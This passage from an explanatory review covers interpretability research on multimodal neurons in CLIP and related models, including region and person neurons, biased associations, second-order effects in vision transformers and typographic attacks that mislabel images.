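Region neurons respond to areas of very different sizes. One covers the whole Northern Hemisphere and fires for bears, moose, conifers and the top third of a world map, while another covers only the US West Coast. Many fire for their region on an unlabeled map. To estimate how common region neurons are, the team looked at the five words that activated each neuron most. For 64 of the 2,560 neurons in RN50x4, or 2.5%, all five were geographical terms such as country names and currencies. This count misses neurons whose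 top words are less directly geographical, such as "hockey" for a Canada neuron. After allowing for these, the team put the share at about 4%, or as much as 8% on a looser definition.

Different CLIP models have different sets of neurons. For example, every model in the survey has an Australia neuron, but some have no UK neuron, and in those the Europe neuron seems to cover the UK. Donald Trump is the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every model. The team thinks people who appear often in the training data and provoke strong reactions are more likely to get a neuron. The data dates from 2019, and the team suspects data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron.

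Some neurons fire for words in several languages, although CLIP's training data was meant to be in English. A positivity neuron fires for images of the words "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". The team found nothing similar for words in non-Latin scripts. Japanese or Arabic writing activates the neuron for the matching region, but the meaning of the words seems to make no difference.

### Plotting weak activations as well as strong ones

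The images that activate a neuron most are a tiny and unusual part of everything it responds to. Goh and colleagues therefore made conditional-probability plots, which show what kinds of image produce each level of activation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on images from the same source as the training data and record the neuron's activation for each.
2. Divide the range from the lowest activation to the highest into buckets of equal width.
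3. Take the same number of images from every bucket. Filling the buckets at the extremes can require checking millions of images.
4. Show the images to a person who can't see the activations. This person chooses a set of categories, with the current theory about the neuron in mind, and then sorts the images into them.
5. For each bucket, plot the share of images in each category.

The horizontal axis gives the activation in standard deviations from zero. Some values are negative because the plots use the neuron's value before ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Strongly negative values show which images inhibit the neuron, but later layers receive zero whether the value was −2 or −6.

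Nick Cammarata made three of these plots and labelled more than 1,500 images. Hiding the activations kept him from putting an image in a category just because it made the neuron fire, but the theory could still influence which categories he chose.

The plots also show only precision (the share of images activating a neuron that belong to a category) but not recall (the share of images in the category that activate the neuron). Suppose that 10,000 out of 10 million images relate to Trump, and that a neuron fires very strongly for 1,000 images, 950 of which relate to him. The plot will show 95% for that bucket. The other 9,050 Trump-related images could all have activations near zero, where they would make up less than 0.1% of the images and be practically invisible.

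### The Trump, mental-illness and Africa neurons

The plot for the Trump neuron used about 650 images. Of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% related to Trump. The neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, as well as to his slogans and "Make America Great Again" hats. It also fires, though less strongly, for people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

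To help with the blind spot, the team also searched the web for photographs of eleven people giving a speech at a microphone, discarded any that didn't show the face clearly, and took the neuron's median activation for each person. The medians roughly followed how closely people tend to associate each person with Trump.

The most negative activations came from images of rappers, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images were about Black or gay rights, so the team also searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each. Most of these images had activations about three to six standard deviations below zero. Specific symbols, such as a rainbow flag or a photo of Martin Luther King, had the strongest effect. This check is more convincing than the original four images because the team chose the sample before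 seeing the activations.

The mental-illness neuron fires most for words about mental health, including everyday terms such as "lonely" and "stressed", clinical terms such as "therapy" and "disorder", and insults such as "psycho". Pictures of drugs and of sad or stressed faces activate it more weakly. Sports, exercise, music events, pets and travel produce negative activations. The name "mental illness" is therefore too narrow, because at low and medium activations the neuron seems to respond more generally to sadness or distress.

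RN50x4 has three neurons for parts of Africa. They make up about 4% of its region neurons, whereas Africa has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. A feature visualisation for one of them contained the word "Imbewu", which the researchers had to look up and found was the name of a South African television drama.

Cammarata labelled over 400 images for another of the three neurons. Flags, country names, maps and other clear national symbols activate it most strongly. Images that activate it moderately mostly have the ethnicity of the people in them in common. Goh and colleagues suggest this is because a flag is rare but strong evidence of a region, while a person's appearance is weak evidence that is present in every picture of people. Medium activations are also far more common than strong ones, so for most of the images that activate it, the neuron is closer to one for people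 of African descent. The top dataset examples alone would suggest that it stands for African countries.

The team calls this the East Africa neuron, but even the region is uncertain, because the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa.

### Concepts without a neuron and neurons with several concepts

CLIP can represent things that have no neuron of their own. When OpenAI staff ran their own photos through it, CLIP could often recognise that a picture came from San Francisco, and sometimes even which neighbourhood. But they found no San Francisco neuron, and the city didn't seem to break down neatly into neurons such as "California" and "city". They think the information is encoded as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated form.

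CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with combinations of neurons, often ones for related subjects. For example, the Trump neuron helps to represent Mike Pence. The lack of a dedicated neuron is therefore poor evidence that CLIP hasn't learned a concept, and a list of neurons can't cover everything CLIP has learned.

Some CLIP neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Goh and colleagues noticed that these concepts often have a superficial link, and called such neurons conjoined. One fires for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another fires for actors and velociraptors. The link is clearly spelling in the first case and presumably in the second. Oddly, these neurons also respond to other things associated with each concept, even though those things have no such link.

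The team suggests several explanations for the link. It might be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet tell the words apart. The words might still be hard to distinguish in some situations, such as very large print. The link might also be an efficient way to fit several concepts into one neuron, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. The team couldn't rule out coincidence, because there are so many possible links between any two concepts.

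### Biased associations

Some neurons combine concepts in offensive ways. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that fires for images of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also for "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". OpenAI lists an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

The association with terrorism in one neuron could be an accident, so the team also checked for it across the network's activations. They drew words as images and recorded the activations for each word. Every image has black letters on a white background, which makes the raw activations similar ("terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98), so they subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. After the subtraction, the similarity between "terrorist" and "Muslims" is 0.52, higher than between "terrorist" and any other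 word that doesn't contain "terror", so the association isn't limited to one neuron.

Some of these neurons may not make CLIP's output more prejudiced. The team also found a neuron for hate speech and sexual content, and pointed out that it might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that rejects it. Whether a neuron does harm depends on how later layers use its activation.

### Death and music in CLIP's transformers

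The 2021 survey covered only the ResNet versions of CLIP. Later studies have looked at narrower questions, and there doesn't seem to be a similarly broad survey of newer encoders. In 2022, Ghiasi and colleagues studied CLIP's vision transformers using feature visualisations and the ImageNet photographs that activated each neuron most. They made each visualisation by optimising an image to maximise a neuron's summed activation over all the image's patches. This worked for the hidden units of the MLP blocks, but gave mostly noise for the queries, keys and values of the attention blocks.

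The visualisation of one neuron in layer 10 resembled skulls and tombstones. The photographs that activated it included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons, which have little in common visually but are all connected with death. The visualisation of another neuron in the same layer showed a disco ball, and the photographs that activated it included loudspeakers, a boombox, a record player and a performer. Ghiasi and colleagues also found neurons for relations, including one that fired for views from above. Another neuron's visualisation showed a crowd of people, but photographs of many copies of other objects also activated it, so it seems to respond more to repetition than to people. They saw no such neurons in transformers trained only to sort images into fixed classes, and they attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions.

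The evidence for these examples is thinner than for the Trump neuron. It comes from the top of the activation range, which was misleading for the Africa neuron. It also doesn't show whether the death neuron fires for the printed word "death". If the neuron doesn't fire for the word, it is abstract but not multimodal.

Newer work suggests that neurons this clear are not typical of transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compares raw neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features. Raters scored each set of example images as interpretable (1), possibly interpretable (0.5) or not (0), without knowing whether it came from a neuron or an SAE feature. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the neurons lower than the SAE features in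 every layer. This procedure is fairer than the one behind the 76% figure, but the study tested a different kind of network.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) forced neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/32 to fire very strongly, one at a time, and recorded which of 5,000 words then matched the image much better. With a quarter of the layer's neurons they reached about 50 words, and with a quarter of the SAE's features about 550. However, similar proportions of neurons and features could steer the output. The SAE reached more words largely because it has many more features than the layer has neurons.

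CLIP might also be trained to have clearer units from the start. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a version with only a few output features active at once. Most of these features respond to both images and captions, whereas an earlier study of SAEs trained on ordinary CLIP found that most features respond to only one of the two. "Multimodal" means something slightly different here, because the text is a caption passed through the text encoder, not writing in the picture.

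### Colours and butterflies in CLIP's ResNets

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in the last convolutional layer because they looked there. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, searched through the earlier layers of a CLIP ResNet as well. They made 495,000 images of colour names, such as the word "red" in blue letters on a green background. The word, the letters and the background always had three different colours. For each neuron, they took the images that activated it most and calculated how much of the total activation came from images with a given colour in a given role:

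$$f_c=\frac{\text{activation from top images with colour } c}{\text{activation from all top images}}$$

A neuron with a high score for the word "red" alone is a colour-word neuron. A multimodal colour neuron has high scores for the word, the letter colour and the background colour. Each image contains red in at most one of these roles, so the three scores can't add up to more than 1. A red neuron might get 35% of its activation from the word, 30% from red letters and 30% from red backgrounds.

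Arias and colleagues found that colour-word neurons become more common in deeper layers, but that multimodal colour neurons appear in shallow ones. They think this is because colour is a simple property that a network can detect early. Neurons that recognise written words would be surprising in shallow layers, and the test can't fully establish that these neurons do. It uses only 11 words, and "red" is the only one that contains the letter d, so a neuron that responded to red things and to the shape of a d would be classified as multimodal.

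In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied how neurons in the last convolutional layer of a larger model, RN50x16, contribute through each head of the attention step that follows. Each head passes on a neuron's activation separately. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, but the images where it contributes most through head 21 mostly show butterflies on clothing. One neuron can therefore carry several narrower concepts that become separate only in the attention heads.

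That example was chosen because it best matched the word "butterfly". Neuron 2384, which was selected at random, is harder to interpret. Its top images show network routers, but an automatic method described its contribution with "kobe", "redmond" and the opposite of "alfa". Some neuron-head pairs also remain polysemantic.

### Neurons that turn images into words

Neurons that connect pictures with words also exist in language models. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained only on text. Another team had connected it to BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, through a single linear layer. This layer, the only part trained on captioned images, turns each of 196 image patches into a vector that GPT-J can process as if it were a word.

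The translation from image to language seems to happen inside GPT-J rather than in the linear layer. Schwettmann and colleagues found the words closest to the linear layer's output vectors and measured how well they described the image. These words scored 19.2, the same as words chosen with random vectors, while words from human descriptions scored 27.9.

To find the neurons responsible, they had the model write a caption and took its first noun. They then gave every neuron a score:

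$$g=z\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

Here $z$ is the neuron's value before its activation function, and $y$ is GPT-J's score for the noun. A neuron with a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 has a $g$ of 1. A neuron has a high $g$ only if its value is large and $y$ is sensitive to it, so $g$ is a rough estimate of how much ablating the neuron would change $y$.

When a multimodal neuron in GPT-J fires, it adds a fixed vector, as the MLP neurons in CLIP's transformers do. GPT-J's output layer can convert that vector into the words it makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14 fires for the parts of an image that show a horse, and makes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden" more likely. About half of the top-scoring neurons gave readable results, but the standard was low, because seven of the ten most likely words only had to be in an English dictionary and could be unrelated to each other.

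The best evidence comes from ablation. Schwettmann and colleagues set more and more of the top-scoring neurons to zero and had the model caption the same images again. Two of their examples show how the captions changed:

| Neurons ablated | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a dog with a cat | a man surfing on a wave |
| 50 | a dog and a cat | a man in a kayak on a lake |
| 100 | a lion and a zebra | a man in a kayak on a lake |
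| 1,600 | a tiger and a tiger | a girl in a red dress walking on the beach |
| 6,400 | a tiger | a girl in the water |

Ablating 6,400 random neurons from the same layers changed neither caption. Over a large set of images, ablating the 6,400 top-scoring neurons reduced the probability of the original noun by 80% on average. These neurons make up only about 1.4% of GPT-J's 458,752 MLP neurons, so the effect is quite specific. But the experiment ablated thousands of neurons together, so we can infer little from it about how much any one of them contributes.

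*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) lists the GPT-J neurons alongside the ones in CLIP, but the two kinds are not quite the same. Schwettmann and colleagues call the GPT-J neurons multimodal because they take in image content and promote related words in the output, not because they respond to drawings or printed names.

Similar neurons exist in models built to handle images and text together. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes some that respond only to images, some only to text and others to both. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) compares the neurons that three models use to recognise an emotion in a voice and in a face. It measures the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, two sets of 100 neurons with 10 in common have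 a similarity of 10/190, or about 0.05.

In all three models, the sets for the same emotion overlapped more than the sets for different emotions, which often shared almost no neurons. Even so, most neurons differed between sets for the same emotion. Some of the shared neurons may have more to do with choosing an answer than with recognizing an emotion. The neurons probably don't just produce the word "happy", because the models had to choose from a randomly ordered list and reply only with a number.

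### Word meanings without captions

Goh and colleagues thought that CLIP's abstract neurons resulted naturally from matching images with language. Language models learn abstract topics from text, and an image encoder trained to match a language model needs visual counterparts of those topics. Ghiasi and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the death and music neurons. A recent study suggests that captions may not be necessary, at least for learning how written words relate to each other.

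Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested DINOv3 models, which learn from images without captions or labels. Their method is a more careful version of the one used for "terrorist" and "Muslims". They drew each word on 96 photographs and made a copy of each picture with a patch of texture in place of the letters. To isolate the effect of the lettering, they subtracted the network's output for the copy from its output for the lettered picture. They averaged this difference over the 96 photographs, subtracted the average over all the words, and checked which words were closest to each other.

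| | DINOv3-7B | CLIP-B | DINOv2-G | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with their capital among the ten closest words | 60% | 55% | 0% | 2% |
| Words with their synonym among the ten closest | 10% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| A brand's ten closest brands that are in the same industry | 33% | 34% | 17% | 18% |
| A noun's ten closest nouns that are in the same category | 31% | 30% | 18% | 18% |

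The largest DINOv3 model does about as well as CLIP-B on everything except synonyms. Spelling can't easily explain this, because "Germany" and "Berlin" have few letters in common. Presumably the network learned that they are related from pictures that contain both words or the same kinds of scene. Size seems to matter too, since DINOv3-B, a much smaller model, didn't place any capitals among the ten closest words.

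In the two largest models, the vector for a printed word such as "tiger" also points in a similar direction to the vector for photographs of tigers. This similarity could come from individual neurons that respond to both, or equally from many neurons that each contribute a little. Gjølbye and colleagues studied the network's whole output, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It is still unknown whether DINOv3 has a single neuron that fires for both a tiger and its printed name.

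## What a neuron adds to CLIP's output

Feature visualisations and dataset examples show what makes a neuron fire, but not how its firing affects CLIP's output. A neuron that fires for crying faces could make CLIP match an image more closely with "grief" or less closely with "party", or it could have no effect because later layers don't use it. CLIP is convenient for testing this because researchers can compare its output vector with the embedding of any sentence.

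### From activations to a match score

In RN50x4, only the final attention step separates the neurons of the last convolutional layer from the output. Goh and colleagues simplified this step to get a formula for each neuron's contribution. Let $x_i$ be the list of activations at position $i$ of the grid. The attention step gives each position a weight $A_i$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and computes the image vector

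$$u=W_oW_v\sum_i A_i x_i$$

where $W_v$ and $W_o$ are learned matrices. Now suppose the activations are the same at every position. Every $x_i$ is then the same list, $x_{\text{img}}$, and the weighted sum is also $x_{\text{img}}$. The dot product with the text vector $x_{\text{text}}$ becomes

$$u^Tx_{\text{text}}=x_{\text{img}}^T(W_oW_v)^Tx_{\text{text}}=x_{\text{img}}^TWx_{\text{text}}$$

with $W$ standing for $(W_oW_v)^T$. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives the approximate match score, or logit:

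$$\text{logit}=\frac{x_{\text{img}}^TWx_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

The top of the fraction is bilinear, which means that doubling either vector doubles it. For a given sentence, $Wx_{\text{text}}$ is a list with one weight per neuron, and each neuron contributes its activation times its weight. Here is an invented example for the sentence "I feel cheerful":

| Neuron | Activation | Weight for the sentence | Contribution |
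|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Rain | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Balloons | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The balloon neuron has the largest weight but adds nothing, because there are no balloons in the picture.

The formula ignores differences between parts of an image and the dependence of attention weights on the activations, which lets one neuron change how much another counts. It also divides by the length of the list of activations, whereas CLIP divides by the length of its output vector. Goh and colleagues call the approximation "somewhat extreme", but they think the bilinear part captures the most important structure.

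### Searching for the text that a neuron supports

The formula works in both directions. If the researcher fixes a neuron instead of a sentence, $x_{\text{img}}^TW$ shows which text vectors the neuron supports. Goh and colleagues then used hill climbing to find an actual text. This kind of search makes small changes to a text and keeps the ones that raise the score. These are some of the results:

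| Neuron | Text found by the search |
|---|---|
| Shocked | "when shocked eyes are placed perfectly after the scare ! via" |
| Happy | "love a smile like this" (followed by a string like a username) |
| Sleepy | "in a deep sleep : dab wink picture" |
| Incarcerated | "mason correctional corrections" |
| Question mark | "is always a question" (followed by a row of question marks) |

The examples read like garbled social media captions, and they fit the names the team had given the neurons after looking at images. That is encouraging because the search used no images. However, Goh and colleagues say they cherry-picked the examples from a set of 28, so it's hard to know how often the search produces results this clear.

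### Emotions as sums of neurons

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. To see how CLIP copes, the team put each word from a standard list of emotions into three sentences, such as "i am feeling jealous", and computed the neuron weights $Wx_{\text{text}}$ for each. They then trained a sparse classifier to tell the emotions apart using as few neurons as possible, and removed by hand the neurons that responded to pairs of words. What remained were short "equations":

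| Emotion | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| Interested | question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |

Some equations include objects or time periods. "Powerful" uses a lightning neuron, and "embarrassed" uses one for the years 2000 to 2012. The mental-illness neuron contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad". Other equations contain stereotypes. "Confident" uses a neuron for overweight people, and "pressured" uses one for Asian culture.

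Because the bilinear formula is only approximate, the team checked the equations on CLIP itself. They raised the activation of the top neuron in each equation while CLIP processed a blank image, and the score for the emotion word went up. So the success neuron, or the other neuron in the "jealous" equation if that one ranked higher, does raise CLIP's score for "jealous". But the check covers only one neuron per equation, and it is fairly easy to pass because a blank image is close to the uniform case that the formula assumes.

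The neurons in the equation for jealousy also aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for it. The classifier selected them because they distinguish jealousy from the other emotions on the list. If a face neuron had a large weight for every emotion sentence, it would be useless for telling the emotions apart and wouldn't appear in any equation.

Goh and colleagues also summarised all the emotion vectors with a few shared factors. Two factors roughly reproduced pleasantness and arousal, the axes psychologists often use to describe moods. Seven factors nearly reproduced a well-known list of basic emotions, except that a group of words related to affection replaced disgust. The vectors come from sentences and fixed weights, without any pictures of people, so the resemblance may reflect how people write about emotions more than how CLIP processes faces.

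### Recognising photographs with three neurons per class

A simpler test of the neurons' usefulness is to train a new classifier on them. Goh and colleagues trained a linear classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and forced it to be sparse, so that each class used only three neurons on average. The right class was among its five best guesses for 56.4% of images, which is poor by modern standards but far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing.

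It works because the classes share neurons. A bird neuron supports bald eagle, magpie and albatross, and one for string instruments supports banjo, violin and cello. The groups roughly follow the hierarchy that ImageNet took from WordNet, a database of word meanings, although nobody had given CLIP that hierarchy. Other groups are less conventional, such as a cluster of classes related to water.

This result shows that the neurons carry information that a simple classifier can use. It doesn't show that CLIP uses the neurons the same way when it compares an image with a sentence, because the classifier's weights come from training on ImageNet.

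### Direct and indirect effects in a transformer

The bilinear formula needs a layer of neurons right next to the output, and CLIP's vision transformers have no layer that works this way. Their neurons are in the MLP blocks of every layer, and each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector, $w$, to a token.

A neuron's direct effect is what it adds to the class token, carried straight to the output. Earlier work had shown that the direct effects of MLP blocks in CLIP are nearly the same for every image, so they reveal little about what a neuron detects. The information about an object is mostly in the tokens for the patches where it appears, and it reaches the class token through attention.

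The other method is ablation, in which the researcher replaces the neuron's activation with its average and measures the total change in the output, called the indirect effect. Gandelsman and colleagues argue that this is misleading too, because many neurons encode the same concept and later layers can compensate for a missing one. A neuron can therefore seem unimportant even if it normally contributes a lot to the output.

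### The second-order lens

Their alternative is to count only the path from a neuron through the attention heads of later layers and then to the output. They call what travels along this path the second-order effect. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$ and image $I$, it is

$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\big(p_i\,a_i^{l',h}\big)\big(PW_{VO}^{l',h}w\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the neuron's activation on token $i$, and $a_i^{l',h}$ is how much the class token attends to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l'$. The head multiplies the vectors it passes on by the matrix $W_{VO}^{l',h}$, and $P$ converts the result into CLIP's output space. The second bracket doesn't depend on the image, so each head has a fixed direction for each neuron. The first bracket sets how far the output moves in that direction.

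Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a patch with a dog's face and 1 on a patch with its tail. One later head attends to the face with weight 0.5 and the tail with weight 0.1, which gives 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.6. A second head gives the face a weight of 0 and the tail a weight of 0.4, which gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. The second-order effect is 1.6 times the neuron's direction for the first head plus 0.4 times its direction for the second. If no later head attended to either patch, the neuron would have no second-order effect, even if its activations were high.

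Gandelsman and colleagues compared this with ordinary ablation by replacing the effects of all the neurons in layer 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32 with their averages. ImageNet accuracy fell from about 63% to 52.3% when they replaced the indirect effects, and to 29.6% when they replaced the second-order effects. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which the rest of the network compensates for what was removed. The second-order effect measures what a neuron normally supplies, whereas the indirect effect measures what the rest of the network can't replace, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

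The lens's formula also omits two effects a neuron can have. It can influence where later heads attend, and it can activate or suppress other neurons.

Second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers that contribute most to the output. When Gandelsman and colleagues kept each neuron's effect only on the images where it was largest and replaced it with its average on the rest, accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that a typical neuron matters for less than 2% of images. In ImageNet's validation set, 2% of the images is equivalent to 20 of the 1,000 classes, so such a neuron could still help recognise quite a few kinds of thing.

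### From a direction to a list of words

A neuron's second-order effect could in principle point in a different direction for every image. Gandelsman and colleagues found that one direction per neuron is nearly enough:

$$\phi_n^l(I)\approx x_n^l(I)\,r_n^l+b_n^l$$

The direction $r_n^l$ is the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects, the single direction that accounts for the most variation among them. The number $x_n^l(I)$ measures how strong the effect is for a particular image, and $b_n^l$ is the average effect. Replacing every neuron in a layer with this approximation barely reduced ImageNet accuracy. In layer 9, however, the single direction explained only 48.2% of the variance, so the neurons' effects vary in ways that ImageNet classification doesn't need. For indirect effects, it explained only 11%.

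The direction is in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so it is possible to write it as a sum of words. The method is orthogonal matching pursuit. It finds the word whose vector best fits the direction, takes out the part that this word explains, finds the best word for what is left, and so on. After each step it adjusts the weights of all the words so far, some of which can be negative. The candidates were the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT had written. These are the top words for four neurons in layer 9:

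| Neuron | Top words |
|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent |
| 391 | woodworking, cedar, heirloom, and *not* swelling |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet |

Neuron 4 seems to be about winter, including winter closures and holidays. Neuron 2914 seems to be partly about expensive vehicles, but its top image descriptions also include a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. Gandelsman and colleagues consider the neurons polysemantic because of examples like this.

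With 128 texts per neuron, the reconstructed directions gave nearly the original accuracy. This is weaker evidence that the words describe the neuron than it seems, because CLIP's output space has 512 dimensions here, and 128 words chosen freely from 30,000 could probably rebuild a good part of almost any direction in it. A few words at the top of the list may describe the neuron well, while most of the others only bring the sum closer to the neuron's direction.

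### Using the words to fool CLIP

A better test is whether the words predict CLIP's mistakes. If one neuron supports both "deer" and some unrelated word, a picture of a dog with the unrelated thing in it might look more like a deer to CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues automated this idea:

1. Subtract the text vector for the right class, such as "dog", from the one for the wrong class, such as "deer".
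2. Find the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions are most closely aligned with this difference, in either sense.
3. Pick the 25 words that contribute most to it through those neurons, leaving out synonyms of "deer".
4. Have a language model write image descriptions with a dog and as many of the words as possible, but without a deer.
5. Generate 100 images from the descriptions and count how many CLIP classifies as deer.

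They ran this three times for each pair of classes and removed images that showed the wrong animal or object. For comparison, they used words from random neurons, words from the neurons' indirect effects, and the words most similar to the difference vector itself.

| Right class → wrong class | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
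| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The second-order words did best every time, although their lead for birds and frogs is within the variation between runs. Apart from dogs and deer, at most 8% of the images fooled CLIP. The results suggest that the overlaps between concepts are real but usually too weak to change CLIP's classification. Ablating the chosen neurons and checking whether CLIP then classifies the images correctly would give stronger evidence.

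The same directions can also help to find an object in an image. Gandelsman and colleagues took the 200 neurons whose directions best matched a class name, averaged their activations on each patch, and marked the patches above a threshold as the object. This got 78.1% of pixels right on a standard test, a small improvement over their earlier method based on attention heads, which got 76.5%. Raw attention got 69.6%. The neurons were chosen by their effect on the output and also fired in the right places, so for many neurons, that effect seems to match what activates them.

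### Neurons and heads in the ResNets

Bu and Gandelsman's work on neuron-head pairs also tests one of the shortcuts in the 2021 formula. If the activations were the same everywhere, each neuron would push the output in one fixed direction. In reality the final attention step has several heads, which attend to different places, so the direction can change from image to image. Bu and Gandelsman kept the heads and positions separate:

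$$M(I)=\sum_{n}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}a_i^h(I)\,z_{i,n}(I)\,W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

$M(I)$ is the image vector, $z_{i,n}$ is the value of neuron $n$ on token $i$, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the direction in which head $h$ passes it on. They then replaced the contributions with simpler versions and measured RN50x16's accuracy on ImageNet:

| Version of the contributions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 70.7% |
| One direction for each neuron-head pair | 70.7% |
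| One direction for each neuron | 66.9% |
| Two directions for each neuron | 69.0% |
| Four directions for each neuron | 70.0% |

Treating a neuron as a single direction therefore lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. This doesn't seriously undermine the 2021 results, but it means one list of words can't fully describe a neuron's contribution in a ResNet. The pairs are also more concentrated. When Bu and Gandelsman kept the top 20% of pairs and replaced the rest with averages, accuracy fell by only about 5%.

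They used the pairs to track how the cars in a collection of photographs changed from year to year. The contributions of the five pairs closest to "yellow" had a correlation of 0.85 with the cars that were actually yellow, and for "convertible" the correlation was 0.71. Outlining objects took far more pairs. Using the top 20,000 for each class, including many with little similarity to the class name, worked best, and using 100 was clearly worse.

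### When a component points the right way but doesn't help

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked at the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on CLIP's final class token. These aren't neurons, but their analysis brings out a problem that applies to neurons too. It is common to judge a component by the cosine similarity between its direction and a text vector, a method known as the logit lens. This gives the same answer for every image. Dreyer and colleagues instead estimated what would happen to the match $y$ in a particular image if the component's activation $a_j$ went to zero:

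$$R_j\approx a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}\;\propto\;a_j\Big(\cos(v_j,t)-y\,\cos(v_j,x)\Big)$$

In this formula, $v_j$ is the component's direction in the output space, $t$ is the text vector and $x$ is the image vector. The second term is there because CLIP divides by the length of the image vector. If a component has a similarity of 0.2 to the text vector and 0.8 to the image vector, and the image and text vectors have a similarity of 0.3, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.04. The component points towards the text, but less than the rest of the image does, so removing it would slightly improve the match.

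To compare the methods, Dreyer and colleagues set components to zero in order of score and measured the match as it fell. The match averaged about 17% with their own scores, 20% with the logit lens and more than 25% in random order (lower is better).

They then looked for components that contributed a lot to a match but had little to do with the text, and found hundreds. Many were linked to words with several meanings, compound nouns or writing in the image. Larger CLIP models had the same problem. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors were even more prone to picking up accidental features of a dataset than CLIP's own text matching. This is another reason not to treat the three-neuron ImageNet classifier as a description of what CLIP does.

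### Typographic attacks

If a neuron fires for both a thing and its written name, and CLIP relies on that neuron, then writing the name on a different object should change how CLIP classifies it. Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford with the idea for this test and call the result a typographic attack.

A controlled test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a short text written in eight fixed places. An attack succeeded if it made the target class the top answer of a linear classifier trained on CLIP. Images the classifier had already put in the target class didn't count as successes.

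| Text on the image | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Without any text, the classifier got 74.2% of the images right. In one example, its top answer for a photo of a chihuahua was "chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. With "pizza" written across the photo, it gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%.

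The team found "shark" by trying out class names, so it mostly confirms that CLIP recognizes written words. The other three ("trash", "meow" and dollar signs) are more informative because the team found them by looking at neurons. One neuron fires for waste containers and for the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". Another, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, fires for piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. Neither "meow" nor a dollar sign appears in the name of its target, so spelling alone can't explain why they work. The researchers used the neurons to correctly predict a mistake that nobody had thought to look for.

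The attack changed only the text, so it gives causal evidence about the text's effect but less direct evidence about the waste-container neuron's role, because writing on an image affects many neurons at once. A stricter experiment would silence that neuron and repeat the attack.

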